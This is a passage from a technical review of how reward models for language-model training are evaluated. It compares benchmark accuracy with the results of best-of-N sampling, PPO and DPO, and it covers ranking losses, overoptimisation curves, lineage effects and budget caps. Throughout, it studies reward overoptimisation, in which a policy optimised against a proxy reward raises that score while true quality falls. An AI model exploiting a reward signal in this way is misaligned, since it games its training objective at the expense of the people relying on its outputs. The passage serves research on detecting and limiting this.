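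Ranking losses have a clearer advantage when a few measurements are badly wrong. Tan and colleagues give an example in which quality is x² and the data are (1, 1), (1.9, 3.7), (2.1, 4.5) and one wrong measurement, (2, −12). The least-squares line slopes downward because the wrong point dominates the squared error. A rising line still orders four of the six pairs correctly, and the ranking loss they tried finds one. But they say they know of no theory showing that ranking losses generally extrapolate better.

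### A bound on the error that matters for search

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, try to supply that theory. They call a design near-optimal if its true value is within ε of the best possible. The error they study is the probability that a predictor fails to score a random near-optimal design above a random design from the rest. In the five-response example with ε = 1, the near-optimal responses are V and W. The error depends only on the six pairs that compare V or W with X, Y or Z, so mistakes in ranking X, Y and Z against each other don't count. Reward model A scores both V and W below X, so it gets two of the six pairs wrong, an error of 33%. Reward model B gets none wrong.

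For a predictor trained on pairs, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

search error ≤ training error + 2R + 3√(log(1/δ)/(2m)) + Δ

The training error is the share of training pairs that the predictor puts in the wrong order, and m is the number of training designs. R measures how easily the family of predictors can fit random labels. The mismatch term Δ is the largest gap between a predictor's error on near-optimal pairs and its error on training pairs, taken over all predictors in the family.

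With 10,000 designs and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is only 0.04, and it shrinks as m grows. Δ doesn't shrink if the new data come from the same source, and it can be very large for a flexible family. If the family contains a predictor that orders every training pair correctly and every near-optimal pair wrongly, Δ is 1 and the bound is uninformative.

### Why two upper bounds don't settle the comparison

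Lyu and colleagues prove a second bound, for predictors trained on squared error:

search error ≤ (8/γ²) × (training squared error + 2R + 3√(log(1/δ)/(2m)))

Here R refers to the squared errors, and γ is the smallest difference in true value between a near-optimal design and any other. With γ = 0.1, the factor 8/γ² is 800, so even a training error of 0.001 contributes 0.8. If quality varies continuously, some designs fall just short of near-optimal, so γ is effectively zero and the bound is useless. Lyu and colleagues conclude that ranking provably outperforms squared error when γ is small and the ranking predictor has a low training error and only moderate mismatch.

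A smaller upper bound on error doesn't prove that ranking is better than squared-error training, because a method's actual error may be far below its bound. If one method's error is at most 0.3 and another's is at most 0.8, both errors could be 0.1, or the second could be smaller. To prove that ranking is better, Lyu and colleagues would have to show that the error under squared-error training must exceed some level and that the error under ranking stays below it.

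The two bounds also rest on different assumptions. The bound for ranking includes a mismatch term. The bound for squared error has no such term because its proof treats the training data as if half of them were near-optimal designs. In Design-Bench, the training data contain none of the best designs.

### Training on better pairs

One way to reduce the mismatch term is to make the training pairs more like the pairs that matter. Lyu and colleagues' method, DAR, forms 90% of its pairs by matching a design from the best fifth of the training data with one from the rest, and takes the other 10% from within the best fifth. This can reduce the mismatch but not eliminate it, because the best fifth of the training data is still worse than the withheld designs.

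DAR had the best average rank of seven methods on Design-Bench, 1.6 against 2.6 for RaM, but the differences in score were small. DAR beat RaM by 0.941 to 0.940 on Ant and by 0.686 to 0.675 on TF-Bind-10, where each method's results varied by about 0.05 between runs. It lost to RaM on Superconductor, 0.506 to 0.514.

When DAR treated only the best 5% of the training data as near-optimal, its Superconductor result fell to 0.405, barely above the best training design's 0.400. Lyu and colleagues attribute such drops to too little training signal.

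### When the best designs are far from the data

Lyu and colleagues also rewrite the mismatch in terms of distance. If there is a limit to how fast the loss changes as designs change, the bound grows with the average distance from near-optimal designs to the nearest training data. They infer that when this distance is large, no offline method can avoid overestimating some designs.

Their bound alone can't prove this, because the error can be small even when its upper bound is large. For example, a linear predictor can be accurate at any distance from the training data if the true function is linear. The bound also contains a term that their proof sets equal to the greatest distance between any two training designs, so the bound can be large even when the near-optimal designs lie inside the data.

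A simpler reason for the limit is that data alone can't determine a curve where there are no data. Suppose two possible true curves agree on every training design but have their best designs in different places. An offline method proposes the same designs for both, so it can't be right about both.

Lyu and colleagues used the Branin function, a standard test problem with two inputs and three equally good peaks, to show how distance from the training data affects ranking. They trained three predictors on the worst 60% of a set of designs, one each with squared error, RaM and DAR. They then tested whether each predictor ranked the best 5% of designs above poorer designs within a given distance of the training data. DAR made the fewest ranking mistakes at every distance, but all three predictors made more as the distance grew. The good designs stayed the same, so the extra mistakes came from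 poor designs far from the data that the predictors scored above good ones.

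## Whether benchmark rankings predict rankings after optimisation

Tan and colleagues checked whether predictors that did well on a test set led a search to good designs. Several teams have run the same kind of check on reward models. They score the reward models on a benchmark, optimise a language model against each one, and see whether the benchmark ranking matches the ranking of the resulting language models.

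### The first experiments with a gold model

Later studies followed a design that Gao and colleagues used in 2022. They scored 100,000 pairs of responses with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and labelled the higher-scored response in each pair as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a policy against each small reward model, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold score during optimisation.

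The gold score rose at first and later fell. Two formulas fitted the results well, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence and a gold score of zero for the starting policy:

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

A larger α means true reward rises faster early on, and a larger β means further optimisation reduces the gain sooner. The team chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to N = 60,000.

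The best-of-N formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best N is about 1,400, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples.

Two best-of-N curves of this form can cross only if the reward model with the larger α also has the larger β. That model improves the policy faster at first but loses the gain faster later. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that the same α fitted reward models of every size, while β shrank as the reward models got larger. The larger reward model therefore stays ahead at every d above 1, however long training continues. More training data also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

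The team also compared each reward model's loss on the validation pairs with the gold score it reached at best-of-1,000. They had guessed that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of training data. The results weakly supported this.

Within this family of reward models, performance on ordinary pairs predicted performance at best-of-1,000 fairly well. But these models all had the same architecture and learned from the same gold labels, so they differed mainly in how well they had learned. Reward models on a public leaderboard are built from different starting models and data, so they may make quite different mistakes.

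### Ten reward models that take turns as gold

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the prediction more directly. They trained ten reward models from the same language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs.

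For each combination, they measured how often the substitute agreed with the gold model about response pairs from RewardBench. They then optimised a policy on the same prompts by best-of-1,280 and by PPO without a KL penalty. They measured the outcome as

(gain in gold score from optimising against the substitute) / (gain in gold score from optimising against the gold model itself)

A value of 1 means that the substitute was as useful as the gold model, and a negative value means that optimisation did harm.

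| Relation between accuracy and outcome | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate substitute | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The Kendall correlation equals the share of pairs of reward models that keep their order minus the share that swap, so if ties are rare, about 17% of pairs swapped after best-of-1,280 sampling and about 27% after PPO. If accuracy did not predict the later ranking, about half would have swapped.

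The last row gives the reciprocal rank of the most accurate substitute, which is 1 if that substitute gives the best outcome, 1/2 if it gives the second best, and so on. Picking one of the nine substitutes at random would average 0.31. Accuracy therefore helps to choose a reward model, but the most accurate model often isn't the best to optimise against.

Random variation between PPO runs may explain some of these reversals. When Wen and colleagues tested KL penalties on the same ten reward models, their run with no penalty gave a Spearman correlation of 0.48, not 0.61. That difference is almost as large as the gap between best-of-N and PPO in the table, so the gap is weak evidence that PPO outcomes are harder to predict.

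A penalty of 0.05 raised the Spearman correlation to 0.67 but lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.52 to 0.40. This means the overall order became easier to predict, but the winner became harder to predict. Wen and colleagues suggest that a penalty keeps training closer to the starting policy, where accuracy is more informative, but also limits the best reward model's lead over the others.

The ten reward models were an easy case because they differed only in the share of reversed labels. In a further best-of-N experiment, the team trained reward models on different amounts of the data. Accuracy predicted the outcome much less well for these than for reward models of different sizes, possibly because the different amounts of data produced such similar accuracies. The team also tested public reward models with best-of-32, using GPT-4o to judge the selected answers. Higher RewardBench accuracy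 generally went with better answers, but reward models with similar accuracy could give noticeably different results.

### Which comparisons predict the outcome best

If the top of the quality range matters most after optimisation, accuracy on pairs of good responses should best predict the outcome. Wen and colleagues tested this by sorting the responses to each prompt into bins by gold score. They built many small test sets, each pairing better responses from one bin with worse responses from another, and checked which sets best predicted the outcome.

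The best predictor for PPO was accuracy on pairs of a high-quality and a middling response, while for best-of-N it was accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor response. The team attributes this to PPO moving the policy further towards responses with high gold scores, which makes ordering good responses correctly more important for PPO than for best-of-N.

This explanation fits PPO better than best-of-N. Best-of-1,280 is strong selection, with a KL divergence of about 6.2 nats, and about 72% of the responses it returns come from the top 0.1% of scores. The best-of-N result is more likely due to the test pairs, because comparing good responses with middling ones can't show whether a poor response gets a very high score. The experiment binned responses by gold score, so it tested the responses with the highest gold scores rather than those that each substitute scored highest.

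The source of the responses mattered less than their quality. Accuracy on pairs of the policy's own responses correlated with best-of-N outcomes at 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the original RewardBench pairs, which come from many language models. For PPO, the correlation was slightly higher with the policy's own responses, at 0.65 compared with 0.61.

How well a benchmark predicts the outcome of optimisation could depend heavily on its prompts. For best-of-N on mathematics prompts, accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome, while accuracy on any other category had a correlation of at most 0.34. A benchmark can therefore fail to predict an outcome because its tasks are different, even if no reward model becomes less accurate at high scores. Under PPO, however, even accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of only 0.15 with the outcome on mathematics.

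Comparing five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Calibration, or how well the size of a score difference matches the chance of being right, was nearly useless as a predictor, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO.

For a fixed total number of responses, adding responses per prompt usually helped more than adding prompts. But ranking five responses takes more human comparisons than ranking two. With a fixed number of comparisons and simulated labelling mistakes, extra responses per prompt still helped to predict best-of-N results, with quickly diminishing returns, but made no significant difference for PPO.

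### How much of a higher score is real

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply if a reward model's only fault were random noise. Suppose that the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Among responses that score c above average, the mean true reward is then above average by

c × (variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

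The fraction is the share of the score gain that is real. The team calculated its relation to accuracy numerically, but it has a simple form. The fraction is the square of the correlation r between score and true reward, and the earlier formula for normal variables gives accuracy as 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Therefore

real share = sin²(π × (accuracy − 1/2))

| Accuracy | Share of the score gain that is real |
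|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

If this model were right, a more accurate reward model would always give better results in best-of-N selection at the same N, and true reward would never fall as its score rose. Only measurement error could cause rank reversals.

The actual results included clear outliers. The gold score hardly fell at high KL divergence when the gold reward model was trained on unaltered labels. When the gold model was instead trained with 15% of the labels reversed, the score fell noticeably under almost every substitute, including some that were about as accurate as substitutes for the first gold model. Two reward models with the same accuracy can therefore respond very differently to strong selection, as in the invented examples with unequal spreads.

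A difference in units may explain some of the mismatch. If the team's normalisation, done before estimating the real share, gave the gold and substitute scores the same variance, the square drops out of the formula and the predicted real share at 80% accuracy is 81% instead of 65%. But a difference in units cannot explain a gold score that falls while the substitute score rises.

### Trained policies judged by human voters

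A gold model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and it may share mistakes with the reward models it is used to evaluate. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes instead. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed language models. It also contains 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses that a program can mark as correct or incorrect.

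To find out which benchmark scores predict success, the experiment used nine reward models to train separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scored response became the "chosen" one, and a response from a random position in the ranking became the "rejected" one. Each copy was trained on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses a fixed set of pairs and doesn't score new responses during training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models.

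| Reward model | Accuracy on correct–incorrect pairs | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
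| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

The policy scored 1178 before training, so training with four of the nine reward models did not improve it. On the usual scale for such scores, the 44-point gap between the best and worst policies means voters would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is too large to establish the order of the last four.

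Accuracy on the human votes predicted the Arena score best, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. When Frick and colleagues gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories of prompt, the correlation rose to 0.80. Measures that involve stronger selection, such as how often the reward model's highest-scoring response out of 32 was correct, predicted the Arena score less well. Frick and colleagues think these measures may matter more for methods with a higher risk of overoptimisation than DPO.

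The benchmark's votes and the final votes came from the same website, and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts came from the same collection of Arena conversations as the benchmark. Part of the correlation may reflect this shared source. When the team adjusted the Arena scores for the style of the answers, their correlations with accuracy at predicting human votes fell slightly, while those with accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones didn't change.

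Frick and colleagues also report that RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. But they had chosen the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, so range restriction weakens the correlation, as in Dunbar and Linn's example of two job tests. The negative correlation is good evidence that RewardBench couldn't separate the leading reward models of 2024, but much weaker evidence that it was worse than the new benchmark at separating good reward models from bad ones.

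### RewardBench 2 and shared lineage

Malik and colleagues compared many more reward models. They used 113, some public and some they had trained, for best-of-16 sampling on seven tasks that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. The models' average results across the tasks had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

The team deliberately took the responses from a fairly weak policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. With stronger policies, too many of the 16 responses were correct, which left little for a reward model to improve. The ranking of reward models on one task then no longer matched their ranking on another. The correlation of 0.87 may therefore not hold for the strong policies that developers now want to improve.

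The team also trained the same policy by PPO with 17 of the reward models. They published all 17 scores, from which the following correlations can be calculated.

| Reward models included | RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 | RewardBench 2 and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Without the worst one | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Without the worst three | 0.66 | −0.72 |

The three worst reward models were trained on deliberately reversed preferences. The worst scored 6 on the benchmark, far below the 25 that guessing gives on most of it. Almost all of the positive correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results comes from that one model. A benchmark can easily detect a reward model that prefers wrong answers. Among the 14 reward models that a developer might consider using, higher benchmark scores were associated with worse PPO results.

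Malik and colleagues trace this reversal mainly to the reward model's *lineage*, the series of trained language models it started from. Four of the 17 illustrate the pattern.

| Reward model's starting point | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, first run | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, second run | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
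| Tulu 3 8B SFT, other data and settings | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. The reward models in the first three rows were trained on the same data with the same settings, but started from different language models. Those that started from Llama Instruct did better on the benchmark and at best-of-16, but barely improved the policy under PPO. The reward model that started from the policy raised the policy's score by more than 6 points.

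The last reward model did almost as well under PPO, despite a benchmark score 18 points lower. Nine of the 17 reward models shared the policy's lineage and were trained on prompts like those used in PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but their PPO results ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7. So above a modest level of accuracy, a higher benchmark score did not visibly improve PPO results. Two other reward models shared the policy's lineage but were trained only on different prompts, and their PPO results were lower, at 57.0 and 58.5.

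A shared lineage might help because the reward model is better at judging text in the policy's style. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour responses from the language model they started from. But the best-of-16 responses also came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, and the Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among them. Their poor results with PPO must therefore come from something that PPO adds. The cause could be the new kinds of response that PPO reaches, or the size and spread of the scores, since Razin and colleagues found that PPO also depends on how much the scores vary. The gap remained in repeat runs with a smaller KL penalty.

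The PPO figures also leave out some overoptimisation. For each reward model, the team reported the best checkpoint from several training runs, so a policy that improved and then got worse is scored at its peak. A developer without a reliable measure of true reward couldn't stop at that point. The ranking of the reward models after a fixed amount of training might be different.

Scores on three other benchmarks, RewardBench, Preference Proxy Evaluations and RM-Bench, also correlated well with best-of-16 results and poorly with PPO results for the same 17 reward models. Changing a benchmark's questions is therefore unlikely to fix the poor correlation with PPO. PPO results depend on the match between reward model and policy, but a leaderboard gives each reward model a single score for all policies.

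### Benchmarks built to predict optimisation

Another approach is to design a benchmark specifically to detect overoptimisation. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* introduced an early example for mathematics, RewardMATH, which compares one correct solution with several incorrect ones. Its scores correlated strongly with the results of optimised policies, while RewardBench scores correlated only weakly. In RewardBench, the chosen and rejected solutions also differ in ways unrelated to correctness, so a reward model can use those differences to pick the correct solution.

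Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, extended this work by comparing several benchmark designs. They recommend keeping the chosen and rejected responses as similar as possible apart from correctness, making several comparisons per prompt over a wide range of responses, and taking the responses from many language models. The second recommendation agrees with the small gain Wen and colleagues got from using five responses, and the third fits their finding that RewardBench's mixed responses predicted best-of-N better than the policy's own responses did.

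Kim and colleagues also found that benchmark designs whose scores correlated extremely closely with the degree of overoptimisation predicted some downstream results less well. They conclude that a benchmark should use overoptimisation as a tool rather than as its goal.

If overoptimisation means the gap between the rise in a reward model's score and the rise in true reward, a reward model with less overoptimisation can still produce a worse policy. Suppose optimising against one reward model raises its score by 2.0 and true reward by 1.0, while optimising against another raises both by 0.3. The first produces the better policy, even though its gap is 1.0 and the second has none.

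Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) also relate scores on their benchmark, RMB, to best-of-N results. RMB uses prompts from real conversations, and a language model decides which responses are better. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) object that RMB and RewardBench 2 check their predictions on unrelated tasks or with a generic judge. Their own benchmark tests both the reward model and the final policy on whether an answer suits a particular user.

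For each of 2,830 questions, a language model wrote a chosen answer that met the user's known requirements and a rejected answer that avoided them. Human raters rated both highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, with averages of at least 4.9 out of 5 for the chosen answers and 4.3 to 4.7 for the rejected ones. For meeting the user's requirements, the averages were about 4.9 and 1.5. The highest accuracy of any reward model in any subject area was 76%.

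The team then used six reward models for best-of-16 and PPO with a policy of half a billion parameters. A larger language model judged the results against each user's requirements. The Spearman correlation between benchmark and outcome was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two older benchmarks of personal preference had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

These correlations are too weak to support Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark is a faithful predictor. If the six reward models were ranked at random, a correlation of at least 0.26 would occur about a third of the time, and one of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues also report a score of 0.92 on NDCG, a measure that gives more weight to the top of a ranking. That score is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of the older benchmarks reached 0.66 on NDCG with a rank correlation of only 0.09.

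One defence of the ranking is that each reward model's accuracy comes from about a thousand comparisons, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. This makes the six accuracies fairly precise, but a sample of six reward models still reveals very little about whether benchmark rankings predict rankings after optimisation.

### What the correlations can show

The correlations in these studies look comparable, but they come from very different tests.

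| Study | Reward models | Optimisation | Correlation with the benchmark | Change of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-1,280 | 0.75 (Spearman) | None |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO, no KL penalty | 0.61 (Spearman) | None |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO on the best of 16 | 0.77 (Pearson) | Small: same website and similar prompts |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 (Pearson) | Large: different prompts and tasks |
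| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO, best checkpoint | 0.72 (Pearson), or −0.72 without the worst three | Large: different prompts and tasks |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | 0.26 (Spearman) | Small: same questions and requirements, weaker writer |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | 0.37 (Spearman) | Small: same questions and requirements, weaker writer |

Best-of-16 is a mild test of how reward models behave at the highest scores, because only about 15% of the responses it returns come from the top 1% of scores. The correlation of 0.87 therefore mostly shows that reward models that do well on one set of tasks also do well on others. It doesn't show what would happen at best-of-1,000. DPO on the best of 16 responses has the same limitation, because the reward model never scores anything the trained policy generates.

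Best-of-1,280 sampling does test the score tail, and Wen and colleagues kept the prompts the same, so a change of task can't explain the reversals they found. But their ten reward models were near copies of one another, and the gold models came from the same family. Reward models with different origins could swap places more often, or less often if they differ enough in overall quality.

The PPO experiments go furthest from typical data, but a poor PPO result can have many causes besides a reward model that misjudges high-scoring responses, including the scale of the scores, the KL penalty, the choice of checkpoint and chance. The lineage effect shows that training with a reward model that scores better on a benchmark can produce a worse policy. Nobody measured the reward model's accuracy on the policy's new responses in that experiment, so we can't tell whether it ranked them wrongly.

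Small samples also make these correlations uncertain. With nine independent reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. That interval doesn't account for Frick and colleagues trying many measures and reporting the best, which tends to overstate the correlation. In the table of their results, leaving out one reward model, Athene-RM-70B, lowers the correlation between accuracy on correct–incorrect pairs and the Arena score from 0.60 to 0.33.

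With 113 reward models, the confidence interval is much narrower, from about 0.82 to 0.91. This interval is too narrow because many of the models are variants that the same team trained with different settings, so they aren't independent.

Range restriction matters here too, because developers choose among the top few entries of a leaderboard, which differ less in quality than the full set of reward models. If Pearson's formula applies, a correlation of 0.87 over all reward models falls to about 0.73 among the top half and 0.59 among the top tenth. Among the 17 reward models, the best-of-16 correlation similarly fell from 0.92 to 0.66 when the three worst were removed. A benchmark can therefore be very good for ruling out bad reward models but only moderately good for choosing between the leaders, even at best-of-16.

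## Reward models measured on top-scored and optimised outputs

Some experiments measure where a reward model goes wrong by checking the true reward of the responses it scores highest, or of those a policy generates during training. A correlation between benchmark scores and final results doesn't show where these errors occur.

Most of these experiments use a fixed pool, in which researchers sample many responses to each prompt once, label them all, and work out what best-of-N would return. The responses come from a language model that was not optimised against the reward model, so a fixed pool tests only the high end of the score distribution. Experiments with trained policies also test the new kinds of response that training produces.

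### Thirteen reward models on fixed pools

Gui and colleagues took their response pools from Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark by Frick and colleagues. It has 32 responses to each of about 500 prompts in five tasks: mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), following instructions (IFEval) and short Python programs (MBPP+). Four language models wrote the responses. Pairing each task with each of 13 learned reward models gives 65 combinations.

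A labelled pool gives the result of best-of-N at every N up to the size of the pool. If the pool has K responses, best-of-N returns the one ranked j-th from the bottom with probability

C(j−1, N−1) / C(K, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With K = 32 and N = 8, the winner is one of the four highest-scored responses 70% of the time. The team therefore compared the share of correct responses among the top four with the share among all 32.

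In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top four were at least as good as the average. All six exceptions were on MBPP+.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Pairwise accuracy | Top four minus average (points) | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
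| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Eurus-RM-7B was the only learned reward model whose result clearly rose and then fell. It peaked at N = 2 and lost 5.9 points by N = 32 (95% interval 1.8 to 10.0). At every N above 1, picking a program with Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B or Nemotron-340B gave worse results than picking one at random. The losses for the other two could be due to chance after accounting for the number of tests.

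The wrong programs that these six reward models scored highly looked polished. Compared with other wrong programs, they were about 13% longer, more often had a docstring (a description of what the function does), and more often came with an explanation outside the code. They were 13 percentage points less likely to include worked examples or checks. These differences don't prove that polish caused the high scores.

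Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, found a milder weakness on programs from the same benchmark. They tested a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Of the 487 programs it gave a raw probability above 90%, only 74% were correct, compared with 87% of such answers on MATH. They suggest that a model that reads code without running it can't detect the unusual case that will make the code fail a hidden test. The programs it scored above 90% were still better than average, since only 60% of all the programs were correct.

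Failures also depended on which language model wrote the programs. Eurus-RM-7B's top four programs were 13.0 points better than average when Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote them and 12.7 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five reward models in the table also helped with some language models and hurt with others. A pooled result near zero can therefore come from two large effects in opposite directions, and a reward model that is safe to use with one language model may not be safe with another.

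### What ordinary accuracy had already shown

The pairwise accuracies in the table make the six failures less surprising. Best-of-2 beats a single sample only when accuracy exceeds one half, so the four reward models below 50% were bound to make results worse at N = 2, apart from differences in how the two measures weight prompts. The other two were barely better than guessing, so none of the six did well on ordinary pairs of programs and then failed on the highest-scored ones.

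Gui and colleagues tested how well each measure predicted the failures. For each combination, they split the prompts in half, measured risk on one half, and checked on the other whether a limit on N would help. Using each half in turn gave 130 cases, and a limit clearly helped in nine of them. They compared predictors by AUC, the chance that a case where the limit helped gets a higher risk score than a case where it didn't.

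| Predictor | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low correctness among the top four | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Low pairwise accuracy | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Spread of the highest scores | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

The difference between the first two is 0.012, with an interval from −0.003 to 0.042, so it may be due to chance. Ordinary accuracy detected nearly all the failures on high-reward outputs, which is the strongest evidence against the worry that benchmarks miss them. The spread of the scores, which needs no labels, did not help detect them.

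Both figures are high largely because code differs from the other tasks. Eight of the nine cases were on MBPP+, and a predictor that used only whether a task was MBPP+ would have an AUC of about 0.87. With so few cases, the experiment also has little power to distinguish between two good predictors.

This test measured accuracy on the same task and with the same language models as the failures. A leaderboard average is less informative because it can hide low accuracy on a single task. In Frick and colleagues' results, Nemotron-340B is 61% accurate over all five tasks and InternLM2-7B is 60% accurate, but both are below 50% on MBPP+. A developer who wants to use a reward model for code should look at its accuracy on code.

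The top four of 32 outputs are the top eighth, a broad tail that mainly affects best-of-N when N is about 8. When the team used only the top two, the same six combinations failed, along with one more on GPQA.

### Whether the order changes with N

The most direct test of a rank reversal would compare how all 13 reward models rank by correctness at small N and at large N. Gui and colleagues' data would allow this comparison, but they don't publish the figures needed for it.

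Only a small part of the comparison is possible, for the four reward models that each did best at N = 1. They scored the same programs and so start from the same average correctness, which means their losses give their order at N = 32. From best to worst, the order by pairwise accuracy is Nemotron-340B, InternLM2-1.8B, InternLM2-7B and Starling-7B. At N = 32 it is InternLM2-1.8B, Nemotron-340B, Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B. Two of the six pairs have swapped, but the gaps are only 3.1 and 0.6 points, and each loss has a margin of error of about 4 points. These four also can't represent all 13 models, because they were chosen for having failed.

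### Budget caps

A *budget cap* is an upper limit on N. Gui and colleagues tested a procedure that keeps N at 32 unless the top four responses are worse than average on one half of the prompts. In that case, it chooses the N between 1 and 32 that did best on that half. They measured the gain on the other half.

The caps raised correctness by an average of 0.85 points over all 65 combinations and 9.2 points over the six with a bad tail. Those six account for the whole overall gain, so the caps made almost no difference on average to the other 59.

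For most of the six reward models, the best cap was N = 1, which means not using the reward model. Starling-7B's gain of 16.5 points only undoes the harm from best-of-32. The best cap kept some selection while removing the damage only for Eurus-RM-7B and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which gained 5.9 and 3.9 points.

A softer form of selection did almost as well. It can return any of the 32 responses but favours those with higher ranks, and labelled data determine how strongly it favours them. It gained 0.68 points overall and 9.2 points on the six. The practical benefit seems to come from having labels for the right task, whichever method uses them.

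### A failure created by the input format

The team also changed how a reward model received its input, while keeping the answers fixed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 problems from MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. Two reward models then scored the same answers in four formats:

- the question followed by the answer, as usual
- the answer alone, presented as if a user had written it
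- the usual layout, with the question replaced by "[Question omitted]"
- the usual layout, with a question that belongs to a different answer

| Reward model and format | Pairwise accuracy | Top 1% minus average (points) | Best N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-4B, usual | 81.2% | +8.4 | 256 |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B, answer alone | 79.9% | +10.1 | 256 |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B, question omitted | 79.2% | +8.9 | 256 |
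| Tulu-3 8B, usual | 74.1% | +5.4 | 64 |
| Tulu-3 8B, question omitted | 69.8% | +4.9 | 96 |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B, wrong question | 63.9% | +0.5 | 8 |
| Tulu-3 8B, wrong question | 61.3% | +2.3 | 16 |
| Tulu-3 8B, answer alone | 58.1% | −3.1 | 4 |

The only clear decline was for Tulu-3 8B with the answer alone. Its result peaked at N = 4 and was 6.0 points lower at N = 256 (interval 3.2 to 8.8). In the usual format, the same reward model had no clear decline on the same answers.

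The missing question can't be the whole cause, because Tulu-3 8B did fine when the usual layout contained no question. Part of the cause is probably the change of layout, which put the answer in the user's place. The same change didn't produce a clear decline on GSM8K, an easier set of problems, or in any of the three Skywork reward models. So a formatting mistake can damage a reward model's top scores, but the effect depends on the model and the task.

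This table allows a small version of the missing test. All eight rows concern the same answers, so the third column can be used to compare the true quality of their top-scored answers. Pairwise accuracy and top 1% quality give the same order for 25 of the 28 pairs of rows. The three exceptions involve gaps of at most 1.8 points, and the published margins for Tulu-3 8B are 1.5 to 2 points, so chance could explain all three. Pairwise accuracy therefore predicted the order at the top well here. But the rows are variants of two reward models, some deliberately impaired, and an order is easiest to preserve when the differences in accuracy are large.

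### Pools of 10,000 responses
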